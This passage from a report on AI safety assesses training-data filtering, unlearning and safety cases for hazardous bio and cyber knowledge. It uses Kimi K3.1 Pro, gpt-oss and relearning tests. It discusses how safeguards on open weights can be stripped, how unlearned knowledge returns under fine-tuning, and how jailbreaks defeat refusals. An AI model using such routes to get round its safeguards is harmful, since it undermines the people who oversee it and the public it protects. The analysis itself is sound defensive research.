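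A trained specialist already knows most of the facts or where to find them, so the model has little to teach them, as the reply says. But an agent could also save them labour, which the reply doesn't consider. It could read the literature and write analysis software while the specialist sleeps. Filtering would do little to prevent this, because the specialist can supply the right papers and correct the agent's mistakes. O'Brien's experience fits this case best. His work is done on a computer, like most of a cyberattack, whereas a biologist also has to do bench work that software can't do.

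Neither position therefore holds for everyone. The 2025 reply underestimates how much explanation helps a novice, and O'Brien's later view is most convincing for specialists whose work an agent can take over. Measuring the size of these effects would require trials with human participants.

### Working out what the filter removed

Some critics object that a model that knows general chemistry and biology might be able to reconstruct the hazardous parts by reasoning. To prevent that, they argue, a developer would have to remove so much science, or weaken the model's reasoning so much, that the model would lose most of its value.

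How serious this is depends on whether the fact can be worked out by reasoning. Anyone who can multiply can find the product of 17 and 23, but nobody can deduce the name of the grandmother's cat. Science has both kinds of fact. Scientists can calculate a satellite's orbit using Newton's laws, but they have to test a new vaccine to learn how well it protects people, because living things are too complicated to calculate.

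WMDP also mixes questions that reasoning can help answer with questions that depend on experimental results. Common sense helps with one sample question, about which attributes a bioterrorist would need in an agent. Another, about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, requires knowing something that researchers had to discover in a laboratory.

Reasoning should therefore weaken filtering less in biology, where many important details come from experiments, than in cybersecurity. A program's flaws follow from its code, and a model that can run the program can often check its guesses within seconds. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities so closely linked that filtering may not be able to limit one without the other.

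A model can also combine clues from different parts of its training data, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises the early experiments. Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found that models could identify a concept from many training examples even when no single example was enough.

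*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests the reverse inference. OpenAI's GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots and could then infer which one had produced some sample replies. It succeeded for some behaviours but not others, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

These results suggest that filtering out explicit statements may not be enough if the clues remain. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve, though two models are too few to show a trend. However, in all these experiments the necessary information was in the training data, scattered across different places. Recognising a chatbot by its habits also takes far fewer inferences than planning a scientific project.

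The protein models are a more direct test of whether a model can learn removed facts from permitted data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on non-viral proteins alone, it recovered part of its lost ability on viral ones. That recovery is closer to estimating an unknown value from similar known ones than to reasoning from first principles.

Some researchers have filtered much more drastically by training models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Such a model should know nothing about digital computers, so they tested whether models of this kind could write Python programs when given a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem.

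The models did far worse than matching models trained on modern web pages, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, one model wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

This test may understate what a modern filtered model could do. Levine and colleagues had to rely on scans of printed pages, and they found that errors in conventional machine transcription cut learning to 30% of what a model gets from human transcription. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Old-text models could also seem more capable than they are, because the filter missed some later text. For example, talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war, so a model that appears to discover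 something could be recalling it from its training data. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether models like theirs can arrive at later inventions and scientific discoveries, but they don't report doing so.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* documents a model whose developer attempted something similar. After learning from 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, the model was trained further to explain experimental results that contradict the physics of that time, such as evidence of radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, but this means little without a modern model's score for comparison. The developer also supplied the experimental results, so the model didn't have to discover them. Whoever designed the rewards for good explanations presumably knew the modern answers, and some of that knowledge may have reached the model through training.

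There is no good evidence on whether a filtered model near the size and ability of the best available could work out a hazardous subject, and no published experiment has compared such a model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one to find out. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. The poor programs written by a 13-billion-parameter model don't settle the question, because the worry is about models that reason much better.

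### Sensitive documents for vetted users

A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage when the model stays on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get answers based on sensitive papers, while an anonymous customer would use the same model without the database, and it would have little knowledge of what those papers contain. The provider could also limit each user to the documents their project requires, and cut off users it no longer trusted.

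With gradient routing and similar methods, a provider can instead give vetted users the complete model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland and colleagues compare the output of models with and without a removable topic module. In one pair of fluent samples, the complete model wrote a children's story in which a boy climbs into a metal spaceship, while the core model without the module wrote a story about a dancing broomstick. A module may serve scientists better than a database if a model needs to know a subject well to judge papers about it. But a database is easier to update, since the provider can add a new paper without training the model.

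Filtering a hosted model could also make misuse easier to spot. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fairly simple classifiers can to some extent monitor reasoning based on text in the prompt, but reasoning based on facts in the weights is far harder to detect. If a filtered model lacks the hazardous facts, an untrusted customer may have to paste them into the prompt, which the provider's classifiers can check. O'Brien and colleagues expect that some attacks will still get past such classifiers. With open weights, the user doesn't have to run a classifier and can connect the model to any database.

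## What developers report about filtered models they have released

Academic researchers usually describe their filters in detail and train an unfiltered model for comparison. Companies that filter a model before releasing it tend to say less about what they removed, and they do most of the testing themselves. Their reports still matter because some of these models are capable enough that attackers would want to use them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

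### A ten-point drop for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It met the deadline by releasing them on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), about 400 times as many as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

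Moonshot removed hacking material from two parts of its training and kept the general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One part was the text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The other was the set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some of the removed tasks asked the model to look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use.

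The company then tested how well the model could find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. According to The Indian Express, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on this internal test, and a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. Few companies publish such a comparison. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank but warns that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

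The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% may be a difference of only two problems. The test probably has 21 problems, because these scores match 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21, and Moonshot's scores for two other models on the same test, 85.7% and 57.1%, match 18 and 12. If so, a score of 81% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 92%, a range that includes the unfiltered version's score. The measures may well have worked, but the drop could also be due to chance.

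Even if the drop is real, it is a reduction and not capability absence, since the model still solves about four hard problems out of five. Attackers can also try several targets. Suppose someone tries three programs that are each as hard to exploit as the test problems, and success with one doesn't depend on success with the others:

P(at least one success, filtered) = 1 − 0.19³ ≈ 99.3%

P(at least one success, unfiltered) = 1 − 0.095³ ≈ 99.9%

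The test may understate the effect, though, because the unfiltered version solves nearly everything. The measures lowered the odds of success from 9.5:1 to about 4.3:1. On a harder test where the unfiltered version scored 50%, the same proportional cut in the odds would lower the score to about 31%.

Moonshot's approach also differs from the filtering in the experiments, where models were never trained on the removed text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July. The measures therefore seem to have come after K3's pretraining. The new model probably retains whatever K3 had learned about hacking by then, and Moonshot mainly withheld further training on the subject.

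### Outside tests of its predecessor

Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than K3, even with the measures. The best outside record of K3's hacking ability is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models.

ExploitBench is a public test of exploit writing that covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% on it, and GLM-5.2, the leading open model until then, scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on the test, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest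 models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models finished it in six and seven. The network was built with an attack path and has no active defenders, so the institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

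Moonshot has since reported a much higher ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro. This table gives the company's figures in per cent, taken from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. ExploitGym is another exploit test.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
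| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

If the scores are comparable, Moonshot's model more than doubled its ExploitBench score in three months, despite the measures, and came close to the July average of the top US models. But Moonshot may have tested under easier conditions than the institutes did. The GLM score also more than doubled between the institutes' test of version 5.2 and Moonshot's test of version 5.3, which could reflect real progress, easier conditions or both.

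By early December 2026, no outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to have appeared, although anyone with enough hardware could have run one at any time in the previous month. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot also released K3's weights. A well-funded group could therefore give K3 the hacking training that Moonshot withheld from its successor, K3.1 Pro.

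### How far behind is far enough?

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro easily meets that standard, since several closed models do better on the public tests. But the standard becomes looser as closed models improve.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a large improvement in December. AISI's simulated network Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted attack path. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The test favoured the attacker, since nobody was watching the network and a configuration mistake made it easier to reach. Even so, Moonshot's rule would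 now allow an open model nearly as good as these two.

Comparing an open model with the frontier can also understate how useful it is to an attacker. AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards for its test, which ordinary customers can't do, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. An open model could therefore be well behind the frontier and still be the most capable one that an attacker can use freely.

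### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

A programmer might build a website that sells concert tickets and charges the price multiplied by the number of tickets. If a customer orders −3 tickets, the site owes the customer money. A programmer trying to prevent this and a thief trying to exploit it both have to notice the flaw. A model that couldn't see it would be less useful to the thief, but it would also build worse websites.

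Facts about pathogens are easier to isolate than the ability to find flaws in software. They mostly come from a fairly small set of papers that a filter can look for, and someone who studies photosynthesis rarely needs them. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. But a model can learn to find software flaws from any bug report that includes the fix, and public code has a vast number of those.

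Programming practice teaches a model the persistence it needs to write an exploit. On a long coding task, the model tries something, reads the error message, changes its approach and tries again. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran Kimi K3 on its own hardware for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it completed none of the harder research tasks on real software. Irregular thinks K3 fell short of the best closed models mainly in working reliably and efficiently through long tasks, and less in basic security knowledge.

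Moonshot went on to train K3.1 Pro for long tasks, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. The company's internal score for long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Agent Arena, an outside ranking based on users' real sessions, also measures how reliably models run commands on a computer. According to IT之家, K3 scored 4.5% below average on that measure and K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above. Irregular had found that K3's main weakness was poor reliability, which training on ordinary tasks can improve. This would explain how the new model got better at hacking while Moonshot was removing hacking material.

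Better models may depend even less on hacking texts. In the Zero Energy test, AISI gave the OpenAI models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Filtering out descriptions of known attacks would do little against a model that can devise new ones.

Programming and hacking skills overlap but aren't identical. K3 scored 55.95% on Moonshot's long coding projects, not far below Claude Fable 5.1's 58.8%, yet it did far worse than leading US models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training on another model's answers, may be the reason. If those answers contained little about hacking, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident. This is only a conjecture, but it would mean that missing data can limit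 the hacking ability of a model that programs well. If Moonshot's later figures are right, any such limit on K3 lasted only about three months.

Unlearning has brought models' scores on the cyber part of the WMDP benchmark close to chance. This doesn't show how well hazardous cyber skills can be separated from ordinary programming skills, because a model that fails a multiple-choice test may still be able to debug a program.

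Because of the overlap, filtering also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If the measures took capabilities away from attackers, they presumably took them away from these organisations too. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that data filtering fails against anyone who controls an open-weight model, and that defenders should therefore train their own models to attack.

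Some attackers can retrain an open model, but not all. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, so IT之家 considers the model practically impossible to run on a single home computer. Retraining it would take even more hardware. The filter could therefore stop individuals until someone with enough chips retrains the model and shares the result. It wouldn't prevent misuse of the skill the model still has.

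### OpenAI's gpt-oss and its worst-case study

Filtering should work better in biology, where more of the danger lies in specific facts. OpenAI tried it with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. In the accompanying document, the company says it removed hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model.

The larger gpt-oss model still did about as well as Llama 4 Maverick on the biology part of WMDP. OpenAI's filters were probably aimed at narrower and more dangerous material that no public test covers. If they were meant to remove the kind of knowledge that WMDP measures, they left most of it in place. OpenAI hasn't published results for an otherwise identical model without the filters, which would show what difference they made.

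OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) examines what an attacker might achieve with gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level of danger at which its safety rules require stronger safeguards.

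The results against other open models were closer. On biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss either matched the best of them, allowing for chance, or scored slightly higher. On most of these tests, another open model scored at or near its level even before fine-tuning. OpenAI says in the summary of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that the release might marginally increase the biological capability of open models but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

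Testing a fine-tuned version is a good way to study an open release, because attackers can fine-tune the model too, but the results aren't evidence that the filters worked. The fine-tuned model may have done worse than o3 because it started out weaker, and it was at least level with the best open models on biology. The results might look the same whether the filters had a large effect or none.

The comparison is also more than a year old. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2, has since released two much larger models. The conclusion that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already download is even more likely to hold now, but it doesn't cover newer releases.

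Thinking Machines, another AI company, used a similar comparison for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also says that finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is important but not sufficient.

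That caution is sensible, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model may be 5% more capable than the best open model before it, ten successive releases can all pass and together raise capability by 63%. This comparison estimates what one release adds, and a developer can pass it without filtering any data.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a filter worked, a developer should first describe what kinds of material it targeted, how much it removed, at which stage of training, and what replaced that material. This doesn't require publishing the dangerous texts. Moonshot has named the subject and the training stages, but it changed both the training text and the practice tasks, so its single comparison can't show which change mattered.

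The report also needs results for an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. K3.1 Pro differs from K3 in its measures and had much more training, and gpt-oss differs from o3 in nearly everything, so neither comparison isolates the filter's effect. Moonshot probably avoided the cost of a second pretraining run because it filtered only the later stages, and other companies could train smaller pairs of models at several sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks. The test should have enough problems to measure a modest difference and be hard enough that the unfiltered model often fails. The report should also include scores for ordinary biology or programming to show what legitimate users lose.

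Besides reporting scores at release, the developer of an open-weight model should fine-tune both the filtered model and its unfiltered twin on the removed subject, and report the results along with how much fine-tuning it used. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under fine-tuning but published no twin. Moonshot published a twin's score, but reports on its launch mention no attempt to restore the skill. O'Brien and colleagues did both the twin comparison and the fine-tuning test, with a much smaller model.

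Someone outside the company should then repeat the tests with problems it didn't choose. The institutes' evaluation of K3 is a good example of how to report such tests, since it gives the number of tasks, the margins of error and the ways the simulated network was easier than a real one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK institute, AISI, also planned to test K3 the same way as other open models once the weights were public. It could do this for K3.1 Pro today, which would show how capable the released model is.

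Outsiders can't measure what Moonshot's filter did because they don't have the unfiltered version. Moonshot says that version is better at hacking, which is a good reason not to publish it. The company could instead let a government institute test both versions privately and publish the difference.

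## How absence could be verified, and how it differs from refusal

Suppose a government institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro privately and the filtered version failed every hacking task. Moonshot could argue that publishing the weights is safe, but the argument would need several premises besides the test results. Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

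An AI developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep users from accessing it. Filtering and unlearning are meant to make the first argument possible, while trained refusal is one of the safeguards the second relies on.

### The argument from inability

An inability argument claims that a system is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever its user wants. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is a baby, the diamond is safe anywhere. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe only while the jail holds. The inability argument has six premises:

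1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has found the ways in which someone could cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a system that fails them could not carry out those attacks.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
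6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real attackers.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start by specifying an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators test the system on practice break-ins, in which it must find a hidden string, and compare its score with the scores of people at each skill level who use only internet search.

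One recommendation is to test the easiest attacks first, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable for ordinary models but less so for filtered ones. A filtered model might fail an easy task because its training data lacked one particular fact, yet succeed at a harder task that needs only general programming skill.

Nobody can write a proxy task for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so for these attacks Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. Even their inability argument therefore depends partly on the developer keeping control of the weights.

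*Safety Cases* classes filtering and unlearning as control measures rather than under inability. Developers would keep checking whether the system had relearned the dangerous facts and erase them again if it had, which they can do only while they still control the system. The paper rates this approach as weak to moderate because many ways of evading control don't require specific facts. That reason applies best when the concern is an AI system evading control itself, for instance by persuading people to help it. Someone who wants to misuse virology does need specific facts, so removing them may be more useful against that risk.

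### The argument from safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from the opposite assumption. Their hypothetical AI assistant would give attackers meaningful help if it had no safeguards, so its developer can't argue inability. The developer argues instead that:

1. The only way the assistant could add serious risk is by helping novices with one particular kind of attack.
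2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the added risk stays below a set threshold.
3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. To support the second premise, a red team tries to get answers to harmful requests from the protected assistant, and the developer records how long the team takes to get each answer. Real bans would interrupt this work, so the developer lets the testers keep their accounts and adds time to their record whenever it would have banned them. Another team measures how hard it is to open a new account after a ban. The developer then converts the total delay into an estimate of risk.

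Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is about to cross the threshold. In a simulation with example numbers, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to raise the risk to the threshold, because novices need time to complete an attack. A one-month response would be far too slow if an attack took only days.

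### When the developer loses control of the weights

The example includes six safeguards: refusal training, identity checks, classifiers that read requests and answers, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and frequent updates. Only refusal training is in the model's weights. The company that runs the service has to apply the others, so they don't protect a copy on someone else's computer.

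| Event | Argument from inability | Argument from safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the weights | The model must stay incapable whatever anyone trains it on, with no end date | Fails at once, because users can remove every safeguard |
| A thief copies the weights | The model must stay incapable whatever the thief trains it on | Fails, perhaps without the company noticing |
| A customer fine-tunes the model through the company's service | In doubt until the company retests the new version | Refusal may weaken, but classifiers and bans still work |

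An inability argument can still hold after the weights are published, but the fifth premise becomes much harder to defend because the developer has to predict how people will modify the model and which new tools they will connect to it. Goemans and colleagues say that an open release needs more foresight, since the developer can't take the model offline if the prediction is wrong.

### What a failed attempt shows

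Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to do the task once. They can't prove inability in the same way, because they can try only some of the possible methods:

true ability at budget B = highest score that any method costing at most B can reach

measured ability = highest score that the testers reached within that budget

Apart from lucky guesses, a model's measured ability can't exceed its true ability, but it can fall far below it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on the forgotten material from 78.90 to 0.00. Quantization and other recovery methods failed to restore the score, but retraining raised it to 78.21. An evaluator who stopped before retraining would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

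How hard testers should try depends on which attackers they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues accept a limited effort for an unskilled attacker. For a skilled one, they want evaluators to add tools, agent software and fine-tuning, and to keep improving them until further work brings little gain. Even this may not be enough against a government, which could have a private collection of software flaws to train on.

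Developers can allow for better future methods by demonstrating a margin of safety. *Safety Cases* suggests also testing easier versions of the dangerous task, since a model that fails those is further from danger. But a filtered model can have a smaller margin than its scores suggest. It may reason as well as an unfiltered model and lack only some facts, so one good document in the prompt could take it from failing the easier versions to passing the dangerous task itself.

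Fine-tuning can draw out an old ability or teach a new one. If a model passes a test after fine-tuning, the result alone doesn't show which happened. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but a developer who wants to know whether removal worked needs a control, a comparable model that never saw the hazardous text.

### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmark scores measure whether a model answers correctly under the test's conditions. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports experiments with reference models that had learned a set of facts, had never seen them, or had learned them but suppressed them. The models with suppressed facts passed every behavioural test for absence.

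A low test score doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are harmless, because wrong answers can also contain dangerous information. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, a 14-billion-parameter model that had undergone RMU answered WMDP biology questions in its own words. Only 8.4% of its answers were correct, but at least one of three language-model judges found practically useful hazardous detail in 13.8% of them. On the 142 questions with the most sensitive correct answers, that share was 38.7%. The judges didn't see the correct answers, so some of this detail was probably false and would mislead an attacker.

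**Probes** look for knowledge in a model's activations. In *Compared to What?*, they detected facts that the models' behaviour had concealed. But after NPO or RMU, simple probes found no trace of the facts, even though the models still relearned them quickly. This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion, based on a probe that performed near chance, that CUT had not merely masked the knowledge.

Probes can also make a model appear to have knowledge it never had. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 69% to 86% on image categories that were absent from the retrained models' training data. Features learned from other images presumably help, and the probe learns the rest from its own training examples. A probe result is therefore hard to interpret without running the same probe on a control model.

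**Relearning speed** is better evidence. Testers train the suspect model and the control on the same hazardous material, or a harmless proxy for it, and compare how fast they improve. If the suspect model improves much faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge. *UNO* (2025) describes such a test on image generators, with 50 training steps on 20 examples. Every unlearned model recovered more than the control on celebrity faces but less on handwritten digits, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence about another.

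Relearning speed can vary by chance, so testers need several controls. *Compared to What?* used only one, and the researchers had taught the models the facts used in its experiments. Facts taught this way may behave differently from knowledge acquired in pretraining.

A bigger obstacle is the cost of pretraining the control without the hazardous text. A developer who does that at full size has already made a filtered model and might as well release it instead of the unlearned one. Comparing a smaller pair of models is cheaper, but the result may not hold for the large model. The test by Deeb and Roger needs no such control, because a model that had lost the held-out facts could only guess at them.

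**Training-data audits** check what a model was trained on instead of testing what it can do. If auditors can confirm that no hazardous text went into a model, it can't have memorised any. An audit can't show that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge, because that model was trained on the hazardous text. For a filtered model, auditors would need to search all the training data, including data from later training stages and answers generated by other models. They would also need to know that the developer had shown them the real data. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a developer prove that a model went through a particular training process without revealing everything about it. Such a proof could show which data a model was trained on, but someone would still have to check what the data contained.

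| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score near chance | The model gives correct answers to ordinary questions | Suppressed knowledge, or hazardous detail in wrong answers |
| Probe no better than on a control | A simple trace of the knowledge in the activations | Knowledge stored in a form the probe can't read |
| Relearning no faster than a control | A useful head start for that kind of training | A head start for some other attack, and ordinary learning from new text |
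| Clean audit of the training data | Memorised hazardous text | Missed text, reasoning from permitted facts, and documents in the prompt |

The relearning test and the audit complement each other for a filtered model. The audit might find documents that the filter missed. If the auditors miss them too, the filtered model might relearn faster than a control trained with a stricter filter.

### Two models that both score at chance

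Verified absence is the claim, supported by serious tests, that a model cannot perform a specified task for an attacker with specified resources as of a specified date. Those resources are money, computing power, skill, documents and access to the weights. The date matters because people find better methods of attack. For the homework tutor, the claim might be that today nobody with only a chat window and none of the family letters can get it to name the grandmother's cat.

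In an invented example, an unfiltered model scores 65% on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, and models A and B both score 25%. Testers fine-tune A and B on the same texts and count the training steps until each reaches 60%. They do the same with five control models that were never trained on the subject.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 100 |
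| B | 25% | 5,100 |
| Five controls | about 25% | 4,600 to 5,400, average 5,000 |

The head start is the share of the controls' training that a model can skip:

head start = 1 − (steps for the model ÷ average steps for the controls)

For A, this is 1 − 100 ÷ 5,000 = 98%. For B, it is 1 − 5,100 ÷ 5,000 = −2%, and B's 5,100 steps are well within the controls' range.

Model A almost certainly kept the knowledge, since 100 training steps could hardly have taught it what the controls needed thousands to learn. Anyone who can do a little fine-tuning can recover it. Attackers who can only send prompts may fail, but the testers can't be confident they will, because a clever prompt might also reach it. Łucki and colleagues question whether this kind of unlearning has any real advantage over ordinary safety training.

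Model B shows no sign of leftover knowledge. The testers can conclude that it learned this material about as slowly as models that had never seen it. This supports the claim that the knowledge is absent, but only against attackers who can't supply documents and can't run about 5,000 training steps. It doesn't show that B is safe to publish, because if 5,100 steps cost $50, as in the experiments on filtered models, many people can afford them.

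Better training texts might reduce the number of steps that both B and the controls need. B would still have no head start, but an attacker would have less work to do. Comparing B with the controls is therefore the right way to measure whether removal worked, but the absolute number of steps matters more for the risk of releasing the model.

A third model that needed 20,000 steps would be harder to judge, because there is no obvious reason why a model that had never learned a subject would learn it four times more slowly than the controls. The developer may have trained it to resist fine-tuning, in which case the knowledge could still be there and a different attack might recover it. That model would withstand this attack the longest of the three, but the evidence that it lacks the knowledge would be weaker than for B.

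### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Token inoculation, the method proposed in *Mark, Don't Erase*, controls when a model shows hazardous knowledge instead of removing it:

1. The developer continues pretraining on text in which a special marker precedes each sentence that a classifier rates as hazardous.
2. In fine-tuning, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker opens its reply and to refuse the same questions when there is no marker.
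3. In ordinary use, the provider's servers leave the marker out, so the model refuses.

The table shows results in per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Condition | WMDP biology, correct | WMDP biology, refused | MMLU virology, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 0.0 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary use, no marker | 10.1 | 86.3 | 45.2 |
| Customer types the marker into the question | 8.2 | 88.8 | 37.3 |
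| Provider adds the marker to the reply | 80.4 | 0.0 | 53.6 |

The score of 10.1% is below chance only because refusals count as wrong answers. The last row shows that all of the measured knowledge is still in the model. A provider could therefore use the same model for vetted scientists, adding the marker only for them.

The researchers also report that the refusals were more selective than those from ordinary refusal training, which had reduced the model's average score on general subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%. With token inoculation, the score fell only to 74.2%. They think a model needs to know the dangerous answers to recognise which questions to refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data and found that models with more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs.

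This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering made models better at refusing health questions. But their models only had to tell health from everything else. Knowledge of virology may well help a model make the finer distinction between dangerous and harmless virology questions.

For customers of a hosted service, token inoculation falls between refusal and absence. The refusal is still trained behaviour, so ordinary jailbreaks remain a concern, but the provider controls the marker that unlocks the knowledge. Gradient routing comes closer to absence, because the provider can delete the knowledge. If the weights leak, token inoculation may be weaker than ordinary refusal, because anyone who runs the model can add the marker without any training, and the model has already been trained to give the hazardous answers. The researchers exclude attackers who hold the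 weights from their threat model.

### What refusal gains from a hosted service

An attacker who gets past a hosted model's refusal once may still be far from succeeding. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the attacker needs many answers over at least two weeks, and the classifiers could detect the misuse at each request. The company can ban the account and, in serious cases, report the person to the police. It also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A filtered model without these safeguards would give the attacker poor answers, but nobody would detect the attempt.

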